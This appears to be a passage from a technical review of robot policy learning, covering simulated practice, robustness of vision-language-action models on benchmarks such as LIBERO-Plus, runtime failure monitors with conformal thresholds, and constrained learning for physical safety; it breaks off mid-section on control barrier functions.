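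Some of the differences are small for the number of trials. In familiar conditions, RL-Co had six more successes in 64 trials than real-only training. The test of starting poses combined four objects with five poses, and RL-Co succeeded on three more of those 20 combinations than mixed training, a difference that could easily be chance. The team also tested only one trained policy per method.

The evidence for simulated practice is stronger on opening a drawer. In 20 trials, π0.5 never succeeded after real-only training, but succeeded twice after mixed training and 13 times after RL-Co. To test whether RL-Co simply had better simulated data, the team recorded successful simulated practice and trained another copy of the VLA to imitate the recordings, with about the same amount of simulated experience. That copy succeeded in only 20% of real attempts, so the VLA's own practice mattered on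 this task.

Simulated practice can also save work. With 20 real demonstrations of the drawer task, RL-Co outperformed training on 200 real demonstrations alone. The team estimate that recording 200 demonstrations takes two working days. Building the simulator took one working day, and the same simulator served four tasks. Generating data and training on the drawer task then took about 11 hours of unattended computing, mostly on two H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors.

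### Where adaptation ends

A policy can still work in conditions that p(e) leaves out, even though they have no effect on the training objective. The A1 trained with payloads of up to 6 kg and still carried 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. It was less reliable when conditions changed suddenly. Kumar and colleagues report failures when the robot dropped abruptly on a staircase or caught several legs on rocks. The adaptation module relies on the last half second of movement, so it detects a step only after a foot has missed the ground. A camera could detect the step beforehand.

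Training with a wider range of friction values also can't make up for physics that the simulator lacks. For walking, this often matters little. The A1 crossed mud and a mattress although its simulated ground was rigid, probably because sinking ground disturbs the legs much like conditions it had practised. But when a robot folds a shirt, success depends on the shape of the cloth. RL-Co's simulator models only rigid objects, so it can't simulate a bending shirt, however its parameters are set.

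Precise contact is also difficult to practise in an imperfect simulator. Shi and colleagues adjusted the simulated arm until it stayed within about 2 cm of a recorded real movement. That may be close enough for pushing a drawer shut. On the harder task of fitting a 20 mm wide peg into a 22.5 mm hole, RL-Co raised success only from 32.5% to 42.5%. Practice on real hardware, as in HIL-SERL, avoids this problem because the robot encounters real friction and misalignment.

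Sensor faults cause a different problem, because a fault can look like a change in the world. Suppose the A1 stands on level ground and its tilt sensor reads six degrees too high. The measured tilt and joint angles then match those of a robot standing on a six-degree slope. The robot should shift its weight uphill on a real slope, but doing so on level ground moves its weight off centre and makes a fall more likely. A network could in principle tell the two cases apart, because the load on each leg differs, but it would need examples of faulty readings. RMA's training in simulation varies the ground, the load and the motors, but includes no broken sensors.

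The six-legged robot depends on a single measurement, its speed as reported by its depth camera. If the camera reported half the true speed, an intact robot walking at 0.32 metres a second would appear to walk at 0.16. The program would then treat the robot as damaged and might replace a good gait with a worse one.

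## What happens when the scene, the object or the instruction is new?

A developer can prepare a walking robot for slippery floors by varying the friction in a simulator. An arm that works from camera images and instructions faces other changes, such as a moved cup, a bumped camera or a reworded request. A person would hardly notice these changes, but some can reduce a policy's success rate from over 90% to zero.

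Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a Franka arm moves groceries, bowls and similar objects. Kadam and Parsa call it the most widely reported VLA benchmark, and several recent models score 97% to 99% on it. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles anything new, because the test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. The objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to see.

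### Moving the objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the LIBERO tasks in several ways and tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. On the standard tasks, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the team put the objects in different positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

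Kadam and Parsa describe these objects as "moved slightly", which may understate the change. In a related experiment, they moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 always failed beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 always failed beyond about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit. If it is a metre, as is usual in such simulators, the models failed completely once the target had moved more than 20 to 40 cm, depending on the model, which is an ordinary distance for a cup to move on a kitchen table.

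The models performed better when only an object's colour, texture or size changed, although results varied between models and groups of tasks. Handling a different type of object is harder. In the real-world bowl task used to test RL-Co, for example, π0.5 trained on real demonstrations succeeded far less often with unseen objects than with familiar ones.

### Camera, starting pose and lighting

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The results for four of them show how much the kind of change matters. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates its actions as a series of compressed codes:

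| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test) | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera view | 56.4% | 10.4% | 13.8% | 65.1% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 38.7% | 6.0% | 21.6% |
| Wording | 79.5% | 70.5% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 76.8% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.6% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
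| Image noise | 75.8% | 49.9% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 68.8% |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst cases as a fall from 95% to below 30% after "modest" changes of camera or starting pose, but some of the camera changes were quite large. The program moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. A knocked camera is closer to the last of these. The program also changed the starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees.

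A wrist camera helps when the fixed camera moves, because it travels with the gripper and keeps a similar close-up view. It also helps when the lighting changes. With the fixed camera's image replaced by a black frame, three models still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks using the wrist view.

Changing the background had little effect on most of the stronger models. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene also made little difference to five of the ten models, but their success dropped sharply when the team moved or turned the target. They evidently depended on finding the target in its usual place.

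### New words and new instructions

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks and dropped substantially only on the long tasks. So although rewording an instruction reduced its success only to about 80%, this might not mean that it understands language well.

They then changed the goal. In a scene where the models had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, the new instruction was to pick up the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the models usually kept reaching for the original object. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behavior when they replaced an instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket.

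Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, examined what goes wrong when the scenes are familiar but the instructions are new. They took OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both fine-tuned on 40 LIBERO tasks, and ran them on 90 others. π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of 2,000 attempts at the familiar tasks and in 27.1% of 450 attempts at the new ones. One person watched the failures and sorted them by instruction:

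| Kind of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a spatial description, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Chose the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right object but misjudged distance or force | 23% | 22% |
| Finished one step and abandoned the next | 5% | 7% |

For both models, about 70% of the instructions that failed sent the robot to the wrong target. General language models may instead be weaker at controlling movement than at interpreting instructions. Kwon and colleagues cite a test on another benchmark, RoboDojo, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot. The model handled the meaning of new tasks but misjudged lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections.

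### How newer models did

The low scores in the LIBERO-Plus table are from 2025, and newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts future camera images along with actions. In its developers' own tests, it succeeded on 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks and π0.5 on 85.7%, while Fei's team had measured 53.6% for π0. ΔWAM succeeded 96.2% of the time when the starting pose changed, a condition in which none of the ten older models reached 50%. Its developers say that changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved.

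Another retest shows that an overall improvement can hide differences between kinds of change. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared two versions of a model called JAM with matching baselines on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one attempt per task. When the camera changed, the version built on a pretrained network called Ovis-U1 succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on 9 that JAM failed. For the version built on another network, Wan, those counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The Wan version gained most when the starting pose changed, where the counts were 45 and 10.

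A single robustness score can therefore be misleading. π0.5 scored 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, but only 38% on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects and 27.1% on Kwon's new instructions. The three teams used different test procedures and may have used different fine-tuned copies of the model, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap.

### Cues, paths and combinations

Researchers have suggested that these policies rely on misleading cues, replay memorised paths, or lack experience of particular combinations.

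A cloned policy learns which actions accompany which observations, but the recordings don't show which part of an observation made the demonstrator act. If the gripper closes once and opens once in a 200-step demonstration, a policy that receives the previous command as input can predict the gripper command correctly at 198 steps by repeating it. On the robot, that policy would never close the gripper. Relying on something that correlates with an action instead of what caused it is called *causal confusion*. Kadam and Parsa note that long observation histories make policies prone to it, which is one reason most VLAs use only the present observation.

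In LIBERO, the misleading cue may be the scene itself. If a certain arrangement of groceries always comes with the request for alphabet soup, a policy can identify the task from the arrangement without the instruction. That would explain why performance fell little when the instruction was blank but sharply when it was changed.

A policy that has memorised a path would also ignore the target's position. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. The paper illustrates this with examples but doesn't report how often it happened. Replay alone can't explain the models' behaviour, because success fell to nearly zero when Fei's team blacked out every camera. The models may have used the images to select a path and then make small corrections. However, black images are also unfamiliar, so this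 test can't show exactly what information the models normally use from an image.

Even a policy that responds to the target can fail if the demonstrations lack certain combinations of arm position and target. Suppose 50 demonstrations start from the same pose and go to 50 different targets. Halfway through, the data contains only 50 pairs of arm position and target, but those positions and targets could be paired in 2,500 ways. If the target moves halfway through an attempt, the robot will probably face one of the 2,450 missing pairs.

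To distinguish this explanation from a memorised path, Park and colleagues moved the targets at different stages of a task. On a task with two bottles, both of their models always succeeded when the bottles moved before the arm had started, whereas a policy with a single fixed path would have failed. When the bottles moved after 24 actions, before either gripper had touched anything, success fell to 66.7% for one model and 72.9% for the other. Both models succeeded at every stage if the bottles stayed put.

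To fix this, the team wrote a program, DPP, that edits the camera images so that the target appears where it will be at the moment of the grasp, while the arm appears in its familiar starting pose. DPP then connects the resulting plan to the arm's real position. This raised success in simulation and on a real robot without further training, so the networks already had the skill and lacked only training on the new combination of target position and arm pose.

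These results come from different models and tasks, so the explanations could all be correct. Ignored instructions suggest that the model relies on a misleading cue, a grasp at an empty spot suggests a memorised path, and a response that fades during the movement suggests that the training data lacks some combinations. Developers would need a different remedy for each problem. For instance, recording the same scene with several instructions means the robot can't choose the right action from the scene alone, but it doesn't help when the target moves halfway through.

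### Moving a real robot

Kwon and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm. After fine-tuning, the model succeeded in 95.0% of pick-and-place attempts. After the team moved the robot's base, the model succeeded in 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions with the familiar object, and in 2 of 30 with a new object. Nearly all the successes with the familiar object came when it lay within the range of the fine-tuning data.

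Every failure was a missed grasp, and the errors were similar within each run of ten trials, so a simple correction was possible. A person watched a failure and wrote a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which a program turned into a small, fixed addition to the policy's commands. With one sentence for each failing run, success rose to 30 of 30 in both conditions with the familiar object and to 24 of 30 with the new one. The policy had therefore located the object and started the right movement, but moved the wrong distance.

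No such sentence helped the robot fold a shirt. Its success rate on this task was 92.5% before the move. Afterwards it failed all 30 trials, with and without a correction, and never completed more than one step.

### Comparing policies across laboratories

Laboratories usually test their own policies in rooms like those where they recorded the training data. RoboArena avoids this by spreading the tests over seven institutions that use the same type of robot. Evaluators compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. According to Kadam and Parsa, more than 600 of these comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than a single central evaluation.

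A ranking does not measure how reliable the policies are. Suppose policy A succeeds in 20% of attempts and policy B in 10%. When only one of them succeeds, it is A about 69% of the time. With success rates of 95% and 90%, the figure is 68%. The two pairs would look almost the same in a ranking, although only the second contains a policy reliable enough to use.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, from Toyota Research Institute, directly measured the success rates of policies pretrained on many tasks and policies trained on one. In blind, randomised trials, the pretrained policies were more successful and more robust. The institute was testing its own policies, but blinding keeps the evaluators' hopes from influencing the scores. With 50 real trials of each policy, a simple comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large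 as 36% against 64% success, so a modest loss of robustness could go unnoticed.

### Unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that did not appear in its training data. Kadam and Parsa report that recordings from other robots and environments were important in these unseen homes. They also report that web data, such as pictures with questions and answers, helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and that its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Knowing an object's name may help the robot choose it, but won't necessarily help the robot pick it up.

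The humanoid maker Figure ran a larger test of its model Helix 2.5 in September 2026. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed in 30 homes it had never entered. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, but this assumes the trials are independent, and trials in the same home probably aren't.

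Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which were strict for a company test:

- Figure fixed the scoring criteria in advance and used one unchanged policy per task in all 30 homes.
- The toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for these tasks.
- An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole task. Tidying, for example, meant putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each.
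- If a person stepped in for safety reasons, the attempt was a failure.

Counting partial successes would have raised the score. A robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time, independently, would tidy the whole room in only 56% of attempts. The homes and objects were new, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that the robots had trained for these tasks elsewhere.

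Figure also trained a second policy with the same design and task data but without Index, its large dataset of human behaviour. That policy succeeded in 9% of trials. Since the company changed only the pretraining, and people scored the attempts blind, this is fairly good evidence that pretraining on Index raised the success rate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of pretraining data from that of its variety, because the second policy had no pretraining and started with random parameters. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and haven't been independently peer reviewed.

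### Does practice make a policy more robust than copying?

One comparison in the LIBERO-Plus results bears on whether RL, which lets a robot learn from its own mistakes, also helps it in new conditions. RIPT-VLA, the only one of the ten models trained partly with RL, succeeded on 68.4% of the altered tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT, trained by imitation, succeeded on 69.6%. RIPT-VLA did not beat OpenVLA-OFT on any of the seven kinds of change, and it trailed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

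RL could still help. A robot that practises with one camera position gets no reward for coping with another. When RL-Co added practice in simulation to real and simulated demonstrations, π0.5 did better with unseen objects in a small number of trials. The conditions during practice may matter more than whether the robot learned by RL or imitation.

Few studies compare the two methods on the same task under the same change. Fei and colleagues list one other simulated benchmark, RL4VLA by Jijia Liu and colleagues, which varies the layout, background, starting pose and wording. They criticise it and similar benchmarks for using small samples, often fewer than 100 test scenarios. A convincing comparison on real robots would start both methods from the same policy, give them equal robot time and human help, and test them under changes that were absent from training.

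### Is broader data closing the gap?

Optimists attribute all these failures to too little variety in the training data, which they expect larger datasets to supply. Figure's comparison and an experiment by Fei's team support this view. Fei's team generated more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied scenes and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

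Most of the improvement came with changed camera views, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With changed starting poses, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The added demonstrations also came from the same automated system as the test, so the results show that a policy can learn to handle kinds of change its developers anticipated. ΔWAM succeeded 96.2% of the time with changed starting poses, which suggests that the model's design matters too. Its developers say it didn't need the large-scale robot pretraining that several competitors used.

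Combinations of changes are a harder problem for the optimistic view. Five versions of each of the seven kinds of change give 78,125 combinations, so a policy must handle them using what it has learned about each change separately. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair. If one change preserved 60% of the successes and another 80%, both together would preserve 48%, assuming independent effects. The pairs they tested consistently preserved fewer successes than this calculation predicts.

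Human video may provide variety much faster than robot demonstrations. Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, reports that people add about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, using a phone app and wearable cameras. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, or five times all the robot data used to train π0.

Even so, removing the remaining failures could take a lot of data. In the water-pouring experiment, each doubling of the number of training places closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to a perfect score. If household chores followed the same curve, reducing Figure's failure rate from 44% to 5% would take about 160 times as much variety. A humanoid that learns from human video could improve considerably faster or slower than that, and measuring its rate of improvement would require tests in many more unfamiliar homes.

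## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail?

Figure's humanoid failed 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. A failure usually does less harm if the robot stops before it drops a plate or jams a drawer. A runtime monitor is a program intended to make this possible. It computes a score while the policy runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### What a monitor can observe

One possible score measures how much the robot's current observation differs from those in successful runs. But an unfamiliar observation doesn't always lead to failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested three such monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts, and all three monitors raised a false alarm in every successful attempt.

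A monitor can also check whether successive action chunks agree. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions and carries out 8 before predicting again. The last 8 actions of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the old chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may be about to hit it. Two single chunks can also differ by chance, when both routes are good. Agia's monitor STAC therefore draws many chunks at each prediction and measures the distance D between the two distributions. If half the samples go left both times, D is close to zero. If the share going left drops from 90% to 10%, D is large. The score is the running total

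η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

so it rises after one abrupt change of plan and also after slight jitter that goes on for a long time.

Lack of progress is easier to see on video. Agia gave a vision-language model the task description, the camera images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. The model needed the earlier images to avoid false alarms. On the box task, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised an alarm in every attempt, including the successful ones, when it received only one image. With the video, it raised an alarm in 9% of successful attempts.

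The last source of information is the policy's own internal features, the numbers a VLA computes just before it outputs actions. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that in one model the features from failed attempts at different tasks lay close together. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear classifier could separate normal moments from those at or after the start of a failure. The *FailPatch* result is evidence that the features reflect a failure in progress, which is less useful than predicting one.

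### Erratic and confident failures

In an erratic failure, the robot jitters or keeps switching plans. In a confident failure, it steadily carries out the wrong plan, as when a LIBERO policy closed its gripper on the empty spot where the salad dressing had been. Successive chunks agree, so STAC's score stays low. In simulated tests that mostly produced confident failures, STAC caught only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

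The added model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this delay matters little because a robot that isn't making progress rarely needs immediate attention. That argument is reasonable for a stalled arm, but a robot steadily pouring water beside the glass could empty the jug in that time.

Agia also tested the monitors on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, using ten successful and ten failed attempts:

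| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The exact 95% confidence interval for the combined monitor's detection rate starts at 69%, and the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The times are measured from the start of the attempt, so they don't show how much warning anyone had before the failure. Agia describes the method as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), who first published the combined monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, also warn that some failures may fall outside its two categories. For instance, a grip that is slightly too weak might look both consistent and on schedule until the object slips.

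### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold causes many false alarms, and a high one misses failures. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs alone. With a false-alarm target of 5%, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 successful runs of the policy.
2. Record the highest score the monitor reached in each run.
3. Sort these scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. During later runs, raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

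If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. For n runs and a target false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 runs. Agia calibrated the chair monitor on 10, so even using the highest score as the threshold could only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

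The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs that someone might have collected. For any one set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate is usually between 2% and 10%.

None of this limits the number of missed failures. A program that raised an alarm at random on 5% of attempts would meet the 5% target but catch only 5% of failures. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would also require failed runs for calibration. Those runs would have to resemble future failures, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows how the robot will fail.

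The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, because new lighting or a new task can raise the scores of successful runs. Gu and colleagues calibrated their monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. On three of five benchmarks, it raised more false alarms than the target allowed.

Even a monitor that meets its target can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor catches 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. If the policy improves to 990 successes, the monitor raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

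### SAFE and unfamiliar tasks

Many monitors learn to recognise failure on one task, but a VLA may receive an instruction that nobody has tested. SAFE, the monitor from Gu's team, therefore learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks. In one version, a small network g reads the VLA's internal features e at each step, and the score is

sₜ = Σ σ(g(e)), summed over the steps so far

where σ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total up for failed attempts and down for successful ones. A person has to label only the outcome of each attempt, not the moment it went wrong. Because the total grows even in a good run, the alarm threshold changes with time.

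Gu's team used the AUC to measure how well the scores separate failures from successes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, this version of SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

The LIBERO simulator ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed attempts run until the time limit. A monitor that only counted seconds could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. This could easily have made these results misleading, so the team compared all attempts at a task after the same number of steps.

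The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, and held back three tasks at a time for testing. No method scored above 64% on the held-back tasks. The researchers suggest that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common.

A detector with an AUC that sounds good can still miss most failures. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of successes would catch about 29% of failures at an AUC of 78%, and only about 13% at 64%. If it wrongly flagged 20% of successes, it would catch about 60% and 37%. The real scores may not follow bell curves, but SAFE is probably a weak basis for leaving a robot unsupervised on unfamiliar real tasks.

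SAFE's main advantage over STAC is speed. SAFE adds less than a millisecond, whereas STAC needs several action chunks, and drawing ten instead of one makes π0 about 1.5 times slower. Gu's team therefore gave STAC only 10 samples per prediction, although its developers had used 256. With 10 samples, STAC was the best method on unfamiliar tasks with π0-FAST, at 85%, but no better than guessing with π0, at 48%.

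### Learning when to stop

Stopping can also be part of the learning problem. In selective imitation, the learner produces a policy together with a rule for when to stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, start with demonstrations from a training environment and recordings of the same expert in a new environment. The second set contains only the situations the expert passed through, without the actions. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when policies are deterministic:

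1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the demonstrations.
2. Choose one of these to control the robot.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy while every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The expert is one of the candidates, and the danger is that the robot departs from the expert's behaviour before it departs from any validator's. If the expert and 19 validators were all drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 20 would be equally likely to differ from the robot first, so the expert would be first in at most one attempt in 20. Goel and colleagues prove that a suitable random choice of validator sets gives the same kind of protection whichever candidate is the expert.

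The resulting guarantee has two parts. The robot rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it incurs little more cost than the expert up to the moment it stops. With n recordings of each kind, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the largest possible cost, shrink roughly as

√(log |Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Four times as many recordings therefore halve both. The length of the task has no separate effect. For policies that choose actions at random, the proven rate is much slower, and halving the bound can take 32 times as many demonstrations.

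The theorem covers any change in physics, such as a slippery floor, a weak motor or a heavier load. However, the two environments must have the same states, actions and costs, and someone must already have recorded the expert in the new one, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unforeseen oil spill. It also doesn't limit how often the robot stops under arbitrary new physics. A policy that always stopped immediately would satisfy the second part of the guarantee but be useless in the new environment.

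The only experiment used a simulated lunar lander, with wind and a stronger initial push as the new conditions. Goel and colleagues used three validators, chosen with a faster approximation of the exact method. In 20 repetitions with 30 recordings of each kind, a lander with a suitable threshold handed over control rarely in calm air and reliably in wind. Nobody has shown that this works with a camera-based policy on a real arm.

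### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the response to it improves the outcome. The tests of SAFE and STAC scored the alarms themselves, so they don't show how many failures a response would have prevented.

Stopping is the simplest response, and it suits an arm with an empty gripper. But a humanoid that freezes in mid-step may fall, and an arm that freezes while holding a tilted jug will keep pouring. Goel's basic guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the stop. In a second version, an expert takes over and penalties are added up until the end of the task, so a policy scores badly if it hands over a situation the expert can't recover from. Limits on force and speed need a separate mechanism because they have to hold whether or not an alarm sounds.

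The robot can also retreat and try again, as AutoSERL does during practice when the arm gets stuck. Retreating can do damage if the gripper still holds a half-inserted plug. A second attempt is most likely to work when the first failed through bad luck or erratic movement. If the policy was confident when it failed, it may well repeat the mistake. After Kwon and colleagues moved their robot's base, for example, the arm missed the grasp in much the same way throughout each failing run, so retrying without a correction would mostly have repeated the miss.

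Asking a person worked much better in that experiment, and each one-sentence correction took only 40 to 80 seconds to write. GPT-5 mini watched videos of the simulated failures and had up to ten attempts at each correction, but it didn't fix any of them. What the robot should ask depends on its mistake. If it reached the right object, a person can say "move down more", but if it chose the wrong bowl, it needs to know which bowl to pick.

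Correcting a robot that doesn't need help can make it fail. Kwon's team applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a simulated microwave. It rescued 5 of the 9 attempts that would have failed and spoiled 8 of the 41 that would have succeeded. A good monitor could have limited the correction to the failing attempts, but it would have had to identify them in the first 2.6 seconds of the task, before the correction began.

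The people who answer a robot's calls for help also have limited time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a robot that lifts 279 totes an hour, as Humanoid's did, would call needlessly about 14 times an hour. Someone who answers that many false alarms may start to dismiss calls without looking.

Changing the policy's behaviour during an attempt avoids waiting for a person. FailPatch adds a small network that reads the internal features of a frozen VLA before each action chunk. The network either leaves the features unchanged or applies one of eight learned corrections, which move them towards those seen in successful attempts. In 400 simulated attempts across four tasks, this raised the success rate from 49.5% to 60.5%. The same network trained without the robot's own attempts gave no improvement, at 49.3%. Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 16.7 percentage points on three real tasks.

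Failure data can also make a policy worse. In another version, Yu's team added the final outcome of each attempt to the instruction when fine-tuning the VLA, and success fell to 40.8%. One likely reason is that every action in a failed attempt received the failure label, including the good ones before the mistake.

A more drastic option is to keep training the policy while the robot works. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, do this only when their program detects a distribution shift, because constant updates can make the policy worse at what it already does well. A second network estimates how closely each recent action resembles expert behaviour, and the policy copies the closer matches more strongly. If this network rates a bad action highly, the robot learns to repeat it, and the mistake remains in the policy after the unusual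 conditions have passed. Yoon and Seo tested the method only in simulation.

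## Can a learning robot be kept from causing harm?

Runtime monitors such as SAFE and STAC estimate whether a task will fail, not whether anyone will get hurt. Success rates don't measure harm either, because a dropped towel and a crushed hand each count as one failure. Suppose two robots each make 10,000 attempts. One fails 1,000 times but only drops towels, while the other drops 99 towels and injures one person. The second robot has the higher success rate, 99% compared with 90%, even though it injured someone. An attempt can also count as a success even if the arm hits someone on its way to the shelf.

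Safety engineers work with *risk*, which the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines as "a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury". A developer can reduce risk by making accidents rarer or milder. Both are harder while a robot is still learning, because it has to try actions whose results nobody has seen.

### A limit on the average

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the robot a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 for each collision, or it might depend on the force of each contact. The aim is to

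maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] while keeping E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost per attempt that the developer accepts. If collisions only reduced the reward, a robot could make up for them by working faster. A common training method adjusts the penalty until the limit holds:

1. Run the policy and measure its average reward and average cost.
2. Improve the policy on the combined score, reward − λ × cost.
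3. Increase λ if the average cost was above d, and reduce it if the cost was below d.
4. Repeat until λ settles.

A limit on the average still permits rare, severe accidents. Suppose the limit d is 0.1, a light touch on the table counts as 0.1 and crushing a hand counts as 100. A robot that lightly touches the table once in every attempt averages 0.1, which just meets the limit. A robot that crushes a hand once in 1,000 attempts and touches nothing in the rest has the same average.

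One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst attempts, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Over the worst 1% of attempts, the first robot's average cost is still 0.1, but the second robot's is 10. Estimating CVaR requires data on the worst outcomes, though. If a robot crushes a hand once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 practice attempts have about a 90% chance of including no such accident. Both the overall average cost and the CVaR would then be measured as zero.

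The limit is weakest during training, because λ increases only after the robot has incurred costs. Padalkar similarly objects to penalties in the reward because the robot has to violate a constraint to learn it.

### Assuming the worst in advance

A developer can also assume how bad the disturbances might be, without waiting for accidents to reveal it. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, did this for a simulated drone that copies an expert planner. During training, their program considers every probability distribution of the drone's next state within a distance ρ of the predicted state. It adds a penalty if the worst of these distributions breaks a CVaR limit. For straight boundaries, this amounts to keeping a margin of

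ρ / √(δ/n)

where δ is the accepted risk and n is the number of boundaries. With two boundaries, a 5% risk and a ρ of 1 cm, the margin is about 6 cm. Reducing the risk to 0.05% increases the margin to 63 cm, which would leave little room to work in a kitchen.

The expert flew in a circle that just touched two boundaries of the safe region. An ordinary copy of the expert entered the unsafe region, even when a second controller helped cancel the disturbances. The new policy followed the circle but cut inside it near the boundaries. The paper plots these flights but gives no count of violations.

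The method assumes that the drone's undisturbed motion follows a known linear model and that the expert recovers from small disturbances. It also requires knowing how the expert's action would change with a small change in position, which a human demonstrator can't supply as a formula. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by experiment instead of deriving it. Because the safety requirement is only a penalty in the training loss, the finished policy can still violate it.

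### Filtering each action

A safety filter checks every action before the robot carries it out, so it can work from the first attempt. Many filters use a *control barrier function* h(x), where the state x includes the positions and speeds that matter. The function is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

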